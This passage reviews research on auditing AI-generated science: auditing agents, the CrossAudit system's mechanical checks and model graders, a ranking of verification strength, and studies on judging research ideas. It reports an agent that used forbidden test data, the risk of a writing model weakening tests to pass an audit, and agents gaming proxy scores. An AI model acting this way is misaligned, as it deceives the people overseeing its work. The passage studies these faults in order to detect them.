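With a good record, an auditor can still find faults that nobody planted. In an earlier DiscoveryAgent run, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an auditing agent traced some stored predictions to a download of test data that the system had been told not to use, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restarted from the checkpoint before that round, with tighter restrictions.

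Queen and colleagues also tested whether such an agent helps human reviewers. Eight people each had an hour to find errors in an AI-generated paper that contained 36 planted ones. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while the four who also had the checkpoints and an auditing agent found 3.5 each, still missing about nine-tenths of the errors. The reviewers without the agent weren't allowed to use any AI tools, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the checkpoints from the effect of having an AI assistant.

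## Mechanical checks and a model grader on the same faulty items

Recall figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own faults and material. A direct comparison requires mechanical checks and a model grader to examine the same items. Dong made this comparison for reported results and for data tables, and also measured how well a model grader alone finds faults in scientific code and in general-purpose code. All four studies used CrossAudit, a system that audits work written by an AI model.

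### How CrossAudit reaches a verdict

In CrossAudit, one model writes a set of files, and code then checks them. Under the settings for scientific work, the code tests whether quantities have units, every input file exists, and any result reported as converged meets its own threshold. Every number in the report must also cite the file and passage it came from, and the code compares the number with that passage. A second model then reads the files and the code's findings, and grades each of its objections as blocking or advisory.

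CrossAudit does not run if its settings name the same developer for both models, on the premise that a model doesn't assess its own developer's output neutrally. Fixed rules compute the verdict from the findings, as *The Last Human-Written Paper* recommends. Blocked work goes back to the first model for up to three revisions. Because that model could pass the audit by weakening the tests, CrossAudit rejects edits outside the audited files and alerts the auditor to deleted assertions and skipped tests.

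In the main comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audited them. The auditor read each item several times, and an item counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocking objection, so extra readings can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never lower them.

Dong is the paper's only author, and an AI agent built on Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. No person rated anything. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report, although it was also one of the auditors being tested. This matters more for the judgements about whether an objection was sound than for the counts of flagged items, which are based on tests, re-runs and lists of planted faults.

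Such a set-up can miss mistakes like one in a follow-up study, where the auditor used 384 readings on the wrong program. The automated checks had correctly confirmed that every condition used the same program. The agent noticed the error only when it read through a rating sheet and saw a program return the answer that its tests supposedly rejected.

### A value of 1 reported as 1000

For the study of reported results, Dong took 74 correct programs from SciCode and packaged each with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Each package had a clean and a faulty version. In 49 of the faulty versions the files disagreed, for example because the report had two digits swapped or gave a value from another test case. The other 25 were consistent fabrications, in which the files agreed on a value that was off by 5% or a factor of 1,000.

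| Items | Number | Flagged by provenance checks | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent reports | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Consistent fabrications | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Clean packages | 74 | 0 | 12 |

The model's score of 49 out of 49 is weak evidence of its own ability, because its prompt contained the mechanical findings and it could copy them. For the fabrications, it had no such findings to copy.

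One of the fabricated results was a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q. In bits, it is

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For instance, if P gives all its probability to one of two outcomes and Q gives each outcome half, D is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The report in the study gave 1000 instead of the correct value, 1. It passed the provenance check because the cited files also contained 1000. The model calculated the value from the code and inputs, got 1, and flagged the error.

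The agent that ran the study judged that 21 of the model's 23 objections to fabrications were sound. The other two rested on wrong calculations, so the model was right to reject those numbers, but for the wrong reasons.

Re-execution also catches most consistent fabrications. Dong re-ran every program and compared the output with the report, which exposed 70 of the 74 faulty packages. In the other four, the outputs were so close to zero that the change fell within NumPy's fixed tolerance. Even if all four were consistent fabrications, re-execution caught at least 21 of the 25, about as many as the model. Missing these fabrications is therefore a limitation of checks that compare files, not of mechanical checks in general. A model could help most when a re-run is impossible or too expensive, but the programs in this study were small enough to work through by hand, so it doesn't show that a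 model could check the results of a week-long training run.

Of the 12 flags on clean packages, 8 identified real defects in the study's own materials. In seven packages, the report described the program as running on inputs from a particular file, when the inputs were written into the function call. Two packages, including one of those seven, labelled a quantity dimensionless although the code's documentation gave it a unit. The other four flags were wrong, so the false-positive rate was 5%, compared with 16% if all 12 flags are counted.

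The four wrong flags came from miscalculations and, in one case, a nonexistent syntax error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar weakness in reviews of real papers. A panel judged that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of their mathematical objections to machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of their general objections.

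### Other comparisons on the same items

The provenance checks had an advantage because every number came with a note of its source. Without such notes, a checker has to find the source itself. *Beyond fabrication* tested this on 211 numbers from papers written by research agents, of which people had judged 158 traceable and 53 unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' files, but for a different experiment, metric or run.

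The paper's checker looks for the number in the result files and measures how many words the text around it shares with the file's labels. It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them. The checker wrongly accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19. But it also accepted only 78 of the 158 traceable numbers (49%), compared with about 95% for the model. When both accepted a number, it was almost always traceable (51 of 52 in the data not used for tuning).

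Four other studies compared mechanical checks and models on planted faults. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, altered result tables to contradict a claim. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, planted defects in medical manuscripts and the files behind them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used errors in the records of AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, added flaws to 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

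| Study | Mechanical check found | Model found |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 553 of 553 | 342 and 319 of 553 (two graders) |
| Nam and colleagues | 27 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* | 71% of 416 | 87% of 416 (majority of several models) |
| Liu and Yang | 24 of 24 | Flaw found in 69 of 72 runs |

The perfect mechanical scores are less impressive than they look, because the people who wrote the checks knew what kinds of fault to expect. Nam and colleagues had a detector for each defect they planted. Their model grader read only the manuscript, so it couldn't have found defects in the analysis script or the bibliography file. Excluding the 14 style and code defects, it found 9 of the remaining 13.

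The gap in the study by He and colleagues also depends on what counts as finding a fault. In 127 of one grader's 211 misses, the grader correctly rejected the claim but cited a different contradiction in the table. The grader was also inconsistent, giving the same verdict in all five attempts on only 396 of 504 sets of evidence.

Liu and Yang's auditor, GPT-6 Astra, nearly matched the script without being told that anyone had planted flaws. It could run calculations on the prediction models' outputs, which most model graders in these comparisons could not. But it also reported many other problems, and 15% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check described something that wasn't there.

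The clinical rules caught fewer faults than the graders did, but together they caught 97%, so each must have caught faults that the other missed.

### Faults in data tables

Dong's study of data shows in more detail how this happens. It used 280 tables of 120 rows each, drawn from public datasets on concrete strength, airfoil noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Each table came with a card that explained its columns and units. Half the tables were clean, and the rest had one planted fault each, with 20 tables for each of seven faults. The mechanical check was a validator, a program that tested each table against fixed rules taken from its card.

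The validator caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables and flagged no clean ones. It had rules for impossible negative values, duplicated rows, the placeholder −999 and improperly rounded numbers, and caught all 80 tables with these faults. It had no rule for mixed units or swapped columns, and caught 12 of those 40 tables only because the fault also broke another rule, such as a column's permitted range. It missed all 20 tables in which the values to be predicted were shuffled among some of the rows. Every shuffled value is plausible on its own, so a rule about a single column can't detect the change.

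GPT-5.6 Terra read each table four times and flagged 65 of the faulty tables. The validator had missed 20 of those 65, all with mixed units or swapped columns. One table listed a mean atomic radius of 1.6 picometres for a material containing three kinds of atom, although the radii spanned a range of 135 picometres. The largest radius must therefore be at least 135 picometres, so the mean of the three must be at least 45. The planted fault had converted the mean to ångströms, which are 100 times larger than picometres. Catching this requires knowing what the two columns mean and how they constrain each other.

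The model did worse than the validator on every fault that the validator had a rule for. It flagged none of the tables with duplicated rows. A table of 120 rows has 7,140 pairs to compare, which is trivial for a program but difficult for a model that only reads the table. The model also missed every shuffled table. A program that predicted each row's value from the other columns might have exposed some of these, but the validator didn't include that check.

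Together, the validator and the model caught 112 of the 140 faulty tables and flagged 4 of the 140 clean ones. All four false alarms were requests for fuller column descriptions on the same card. If only objections about the planted fault count, the model alone caught 61 faulty tables, the two together caught 110, and neither flagged a clean table.

This low false-positive rate depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables, and in at least 48 cases it was wrong about something as basic as the number of rows or whether a column was missing.

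Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review computer hardware designs written as code. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs left by another language model in 28 of 504 cases, and artificial bugs in 9 of 504.

### One step or the whole problem

Dong measured the model grader alone on scientific code, comparing it against SciCode's tests, some of which are defective. The grader read 81 programs that failed the tests and 150 that passed, eight times each.

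Every program implemented one step of a SciCode problem. The first version of the task opened with the whole problem, and the auditor flagged most of the correct programs, in some cases because a single step didn't solve the entire problem. The second version used the same programs but named the step as the work to be checked, moved the full problem to the end as context, and told the auditor not to expect the functions from earlier steps.

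| Task given to the auditor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The auditor flagged 49 fewer correct programs and 12 fewer faulty ones. If 10% of programs were faulty, precision would rise from 12% to 18%. The drop in recall is the less certain of the two changes, because the faulty programs came from only 30 problems.

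More detailed instructions don't always help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Mahmud found that asking three models for their reasons before their verdict, rather than after it, raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help if they still had to give the verdict first.

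### Eight readings of the same program

The general-purpose code consisted of short Python functions with two sets of tests, one visible to the model that wrote the functions and one hidden. Dong counted a function as faulty if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The recall figures therefore cover only harder cases, the 110 faulty functions that the visible tests missed.

One reading caught 10.7% of the faults, and eight readings caught 30.0%, with a false-positive rate of 16.0%. The eighth reading added 1.9 percentage points, so further readings would probably have found more. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each fault, eight would catch 1 − 0.893⁸, or 60%. The actual figure is half that because the readings often found the same faults.

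Repeated readings gave a worse trade-off between recall and false positives on scientific code than on general-purpose code. On scientific code with the single-step wording, going from one reading to eight raised recall by 11 points and the false-positive rate by 16. On general-purpose code, recall rose by about 1.7 points for every one-point rise in the false-positive rate.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) found that separate reviews by the same model identified different defects, and that merging the reviews raised recall. Mahmud took a majority vote of five readings and saw no improvement. These results are compatible, because merging keeps objections that only one reading raised, while a majority vote discards them. Voting could also change little in Mahmud's study, because 93% to 94% of the items received the same verdict all five times.

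Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions changed Dong's results more than adding seven readings did. The sentence told the auditor to find what the visible tests didn't cover. With it, recall over eight readings rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, and the false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 36.7%. A separate test didn't establish that the extra objections led to better code after a revision.

The comparison between developers is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer as the model that wrote the functions, blocked only 4 of the 110 faulty ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 33. This gap seems to support CrossAudit's rule that the writing and grading models must come from different developers, but Sonnet also blocked far fewer correct functions (3.3%) and often labeled its objections advisory rather than blocking. When advisory objections are counted too, Sonnet flagged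 59.1% of the faulty functions and Terra flagged 34.5%. Sonnet also ran at a setting that made its answers nearly identical each time, so repeated readings could add little.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that review by a model from another developer can improve code or make it worse. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the revisions fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the revisions fixed 3 and broke 13. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, they fixed 21 and broke 6, so in this study, which model did the reviewing mattered more than whether it came from a different developer.

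### Faults that the specification doesn't settle

For 57 of the 110 faulty functions, none of the 20 readings by three models found the fault. Two model raters judged that in 44 of these, the written specification did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. Suppose a specification asks for the largest number in a list but doesn't mention empty lists. A hidden test might expect the function to return nothing for an empty list, while the function stops with an error. A reader who has only the specification can't tell which behaviour is right.

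The figure of 44 is uncertain because one of the raters was the agent that ran the study, and an earlier classification had attributed 46 of the same 57 cases to inputs that the visible tests didn't exercise. It has some outside support from another paper, which had already named twelve of the benchmark's tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of them were among Dong's faulty functions, and the raters had independently classified nine of those as cases the specification doesn't settle.

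Dong also tested the explanation by changing the specifications. For 32 of the missed functions, a model given the inputs that caused the failure, but not the expected outputs, added a rule to the specification. The auditor then correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32 faults, compared with none using the original specifications and none when control text of equal length was added instead.

In all nine successes, the new rule didn't conflict with the hidden tests. These successes came from only five problems, too few to rule out chance. In 23 of the 32 cases, the model had guessed a rule that contradicted the tests entirely, and the auditor diagnosed none of those faults.

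## Which checks exist at each stage of research

The studies in the previous section compared checks on code, data tables and reported results, which a program or a model can examine directly. Other stages offer much less to examine. For example, when the agent behind the review-sorting paper proposes its idea, there is no code to run or results file to read. Ding and colleagues built their survey of automated research around this difference. They ranked eight kinds of check by strength, described which are available at each stage, and recorded what evidence 24 research systems release.

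### Eight kinds of check

The ranking depends on whether passing the check implies that the claim is true and whether an agent can pass it without being right.

| Rank | Check | Typical use | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checker | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the claim in words |
| 2 | Executable test | Coding | The right number comes from the wrong mechanism |
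| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The instruments can't detect the relevant difference |
| 4 | Source grounding | Literature reviews | The source is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it |
| 5 | Proxy reward | Loops steered by an internal score | The agent raises the score without improving the result |
| 6 | Expert judgement | Work shared by people and AI | The expert doesn't see the faulty part |
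| 7 | Agreement among agents | Teams of AI agents | The agents share a blind spot |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | Model grading | The model favours familiar text |

The two ends of the ranking are the easiest to justify. At one end, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how it is worded. At the other, the ChemCrow paper, which describes a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

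A physical measurement doesn't depend on what the agent writes, but someone still has to interpret it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and critics later questioned how it had identified them. Learned verifiers, a type of proxy reward, are models trained to predict whether work is correct. Ding and colleagues rank them below executable tests because they can fail without warning on unfamiliar work, while a test either runs or produces a visible error.

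Experts rank only sixth because they can't judge what they don't see. The survey cites an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent never completed a full task when the people guiding it saw only its visible output. Its results improved when the feedback drew on the code.

The ranking applies to individual claims, so one paper can have claims at several levels. An auditor can re-run the review-sorting code to check the 91.4% figure, but the explanation that sorting caused the gain may rest on a model's opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can give the others undeserved credibility.

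### Problems with the ranking

Ding and colleagues argue for this order but don't measure it, and their two questions can give different answers. An executable test can prove more about a program than a measurement proves about a material, but an agent may be able to edit the test or exploit a flaw in it, which it usually can't do to a laboratory instrument. The survey ranks executable tests above physical experiments, yet elsewhere calls physical experiments the strongest grounding available to a research agent. It also puts learned verifiers fifth in the main text and second in an appendix table.

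Both questions concern only what a pass means. They don't cover sound work that a check rejects, such as the correct solutions that failed SciCode's defective tests, or faults that a check can't detect. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a pass than to which check will find the most faults. A model's opinion ranks last, for example, but in Dong's study a model caught most of the fabrications that provenance checks had missed.

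### Weak at both ends, strong in the middle

The survey's account of the stages is qualitative. The table combines it with the number of systems, out of 24, that automate each stage.

| Stage | Systems | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | 10 | A judgement of novelty |
| Writing code | 15 | Executable tests |
| Running experiments | 17 | Re-execution or a held-out score |
| Reviewing | 12 | A language model's opinion |
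| Using results to choose the next step | 11 | Usually an internal score |

A research idea is a claim about something nobody knows yet, so the usual check is whether it is new, which is little evidence that it is right. Checks become much stronger once there is code to run, and weaken again when one model reviews another's work. The strength of the checks therefore follows an upside-down U, although Ding and colleagues call the pattern U-shaped.

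Literature search and writing don't fit this curve. The main check at both stages is whether the cited sources support the text, and this check is feasible in principle but not yet reliable.

Experimental design comes between the idea and the code, and 15 of the systems automate it. According to the survey, agents often check that a hypothesis is specific and that the experiment finishes, but rarely that only one thing differs between the conditions or that there are enough runs to distinguish an effect from noise. The usual checks would miss the unequal training time in the review-sorting example.

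An auditor can check design more thoroughly by running another experiment. The survey cites Shah (2026), which studied how to find the decision that caused an agent's result. Re-running the agent's work with one step changed identified that decision far more reliably than asking a model to find it in the record, which did little better than chance. Checks on design are therefore weak partly because experiments cost money. An auditor could equalise the training times and run both classifiers again, but could not run a similar test of whether an idea is important, whatever the budget.

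Ding and colleagues also claim that most research by language-model agents relies on the lower levels of the ranking, but their appendix doesn't clearly support this. Of the 206 entries it assigns to a level, 101 are in the top three. This count can't settle the question, because the appendix covers only works they chose to cite and ranks each field by the strongest check available, whether or not anyone used it.

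### What the 24 systems release

Ding and colleagues searched for papers up to June 2026 to find out what would be available to an outside auditor. They found 125 distinct records, of which 35 met their definition. They read 26 in full, including 24 descriptions of systems that can run.

Twenty of the 24 systems (83%) release their code, and nine (38%) release random seeds or execution traces. Of those nine, three release seeds and eight release traces, according to the survey's full table. Eleven systems release code but neither seeds nor traces. The 83% may overstate how many systems have usable code, because the survey didn't test whether any of it runs. Seventeen systems (71%) release their prompts, and 16 (67%) disclose how they selected their results.

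Nine of the 24 systems (38%) report checking whether their output is new. The share is low partly because the 24 include systems like SWE-agent, which repairs software and has no research ideas to check. Of the ten systems that generate ideas, seven report a novelty check. All of these checks are automated literature searches, and the survey found no system that reports independent evidence of how reliable its check is.

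### Which results steer the next experiment

Nine of the 24 systems run a closed loop, in which the result of one experiment determines what the system does next. For each, Ding and colleagues asked whether an external oracle, such as a physical measurement, determined that next step.

Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020, met this standard. It measures a sample, updates a statistical model and uses it to choose the next experiment. CAMEO predates research agents built on language models. Seven of the others, including two versions of The AI Scientist, use an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer to guide their work. The ninth, Claw AI Lab, claims to have a closed loop, but the released material doesn't show how results feed back.

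Two newer systems work on materials. ChatBattery searches for battery materials, and its final candidate was made in a laboratory, but the laboratory results didn't guide the search. MASTER optimises a computed score, and a human expert reads the results afterwards.

The one-in-nine figure is weak evidence about automated science as a whole, because the survey concentrates on computational research, where physical measurements are rare, and its team added CAMEO by hand as a contrast. The survey also describes a system that tests hypotheses in a closed loop on real optical hardware, but the count doesn't include it.

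The classification of the other loops is also debatable. SR-Scientist searches for equations that fit data, and its benchmark score guides the loop. The survey classifies such loops as proxy rewards, the fifth level, but it also describes testing a proposed equation on held-out data as a particularly clear case of an executable test, the second level.

### How reliable the counts are

With 24 systems, a rate of 38% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the uncertainty is greater still because the systems aren't a random sample of the field. The gap between releasing code and releasing seeds or traces is large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty. Every system that releases seeds or traces also releases its code, and eleven release code but neither seeds nor traces.

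One person did the main coding. A second coder reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first 90% of the time on released artifacts, 60% on novelty checks and result-selection disclosures, and 50% on autonomy levels. The count of nine closed loops depends on the autonomy levels, the least reliable item.

Some of the agreement would occur by chance. For result selection, the first coder marked 16 systems "yes", one "no" and seven "not disclosed". Two coders who assigned these labels at random in the same proportions would agree 53% of the time, so 60% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.15.

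The second coder read only the abstracts, while the first had read the full papers, so some disagreements may reflect missing information rather than different judgements. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code, seeds or traces. A second reading of the full papers would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

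### Empirical and conceptual research

The available checks also depend on the kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses this for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and divides research by how people evaluate it.

Some research succeeds if it improves a number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. Anthropic's automated researchers could work on an alignment problem this way because it had a score to optimise. In most empirical science, evaluators ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or an interpretation fits the data, but they can test their answers with new experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, evaluators have neither timely experiments nor formal proofs, so they can only think and argue about the work.

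Research is conceptual in this sense if evidence is lacking when someone has to judge it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual, because experiments and mathematics could test it. A forecast does count, even though events will eventually show whether it was right.

Alignment research includes both empirical and conceptual work. One empirical result is that language models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways. An auditor can repeat the training, try another model and measure the behaviour again. A safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual. The auditor can re-run the experiments it cites, but they may not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. For the conceptual part of the argument, the auditor can use only the lower levels of Ding and colleagues'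 ranking.

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because disagreements persist for so long. But philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about the answers to the big questions, so expert review still has some value. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers won't correct the flaw if they all share it.

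Model graders don't yet fill this gap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in tests by the evaluation group METR, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The line between empirical and conceptual research isn't sharp. A commenter on the LessWrong page for Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different figures. Choosing between them requires an argument about what each experiment measured. Replying to another critic, Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but maintained that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make research easy to verify.

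### Open-ended research

Empirical research can also be hard to check when the question is open-ended. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. It points out that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

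Re-running the agents' code could not have replaced these reviews, because the main faults were in the agents' decisions. The agents proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned those directions after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually well qualified. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to show whether the gap is growing.

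During the work, the agents obtained AI reviews that raised many of the objections the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction.

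## Judging ideas before any experiment is run

An idea such as training on short reviews before long ones is a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run, so an auditor has no ground truth to check a judgement against. Researchers use three substitutes: ratings from experts or models, the results of carrying out the idea, and whether the field later publishes something similar. Ratings take minutes, but they record opinions. Carrying out an idea can take months, and the result also depends on the implementation. If the training library reshuffles the sorted reviews, a good idea will look useless. Waiting for publications takes years and favours ideas that other researchers also found attractive.

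### Ratings before and after the work

In a 2024 study by a Stanford team with more than 100 natural language processing (NLP) researchers, experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that the experts judged the model's ideas significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

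The 2025 paper reports what happened when 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Participants chose topics they knew and received a random idea within them. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

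| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas the difference isn't statistically significant. Treating each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point makes it significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether they were worse than the human ideas.

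Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. It probably matters more for audits that even experts' ratings of an idea did not predict well how experts would rate the finished project. For most measures, the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores the correlation was moderately negative. The later scores are still opinions, though, and came from a new round of reviewing.

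### Novelty ratings and later results

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings of ideas with measured performance rather than a second round of opinions. Agents worked on seven open problems from machine-learning competitions, such as making a model forget part of its training data. OpenAI's o1 rated the idea behind each solution from 1 to 5 for innovativeness and four other qualities, and each competition's own metric measured the solution's effectiveness. Across all valid solutions with a test score, the Spearman correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed and values near 0 mean they are unrelated.

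This figure shows that o1's novelty ratings were useless for predicting performance on these tasks. It doesn't show that o1 misjudged novelty, since an innovative method can still fail. The tasks also made prediction hard. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry, and if most solutions do poorly, there is little variation to predict. Some ideas may have failed because of bad code, and even giving an agent ideas from leading human solutions didn't consistently improve its results.

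Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, simulated waiting for the field. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas, 100 of them with access to papers published before June 2023 and 100 from a topic name alone. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea matched a paper if a program that measures the similarity of scientific texts scored the pair at 0.96 or more. Each matching paper was worth

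0.6c + 0.4v,

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the value of its best match, or zero if it had none.

Of the ideas written with access to papers, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others. A model grader, Qwen3 32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). For the 100 ideas written with access to papers, its novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the match scores. For the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which isn't statistically significant.

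Jiang concludes that model graders overvalue ideas that merely sound new. One proposal for a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment got 8 out of 10 but matched nothing, because it was too vague to resemble any particular paper. But the match score rewards similarity to other people's published work, and a truly unusual idea is less likely to have a match, so even a perfect judge's novelty ratings might correlate negatively with the score. The score is also a weak measure of influence. The median idea in the first group scored 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 that a top-conference paper earns with no citations. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers that the model's ideas seemed to anticipate.

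Model graders and experts can also disagree about novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 papers and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. Model graders rated the alternatives as more novel, while experts preferred the papers' original questions. The graders' result partly reflects the scoring, which compared the best of five alternatives with a single original. If ratings were random and never tied, the best alternative would beat the original five times out of six. The scoring can't explain why experts preferred the originals.

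In a small blind study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with a rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature didn't prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some may really have been better.

### Whether a plan can test its hypothesis

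A judge might do better if asked only whether the planned experiment could test the idea at all. A plan that compares two review classifiers but trains one for longer is unsound whatever the result. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify 1,099 proposals as sound or unsound. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results.

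The labels came from the conference reviewers' scores for soundness. Papers averaging 3 or more counted as sound (641), those averaging 2 or less counted as unsound (458), and the benchmark excluded the rest. Ho and colleagues use "false positive" for an unsound proposal that passes. The table instead counts a rejection as a positive, so recall is the share of unsound proposals that the models rejected. The strict instructions told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong.

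| Model | Instructions | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% |
| Average of 12 models | Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 64.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 100% | 100% |

With standard instructions, the models passed about three-quarters of the unsound proposals. With strict instructions, they caught most of these but also rejected most of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. A rejection from a lenient model can still be informative. About 88% of the proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected under standard instructions were labeled unsound, though that share would fall to 53% if only 10% of all proposals were unsound.

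These labels are reviewers' opinions, not outcomes. The reviewers had read the complete papers, so impressive results may have raised the soundness score of a plan that looked weak on its own. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still passed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound.

The paper's percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers' labels on 260 of the 327 proposals, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53. The researchers rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that were sound by the reviewers' labels. Since only one researcher judged each proposal, it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from the missing results and how much from ordinary differences in judgment. A sound experiment can refute the idea it tests, so neither set of labels shows whether a hypothesis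 was correct.

Models do recognise severe faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment clearly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

### How closely graders agree with experts

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether model graders can stand in for experts. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 50 research proposals written by nine AI systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best model graders correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues call model graders a reasonable proxy for experts.

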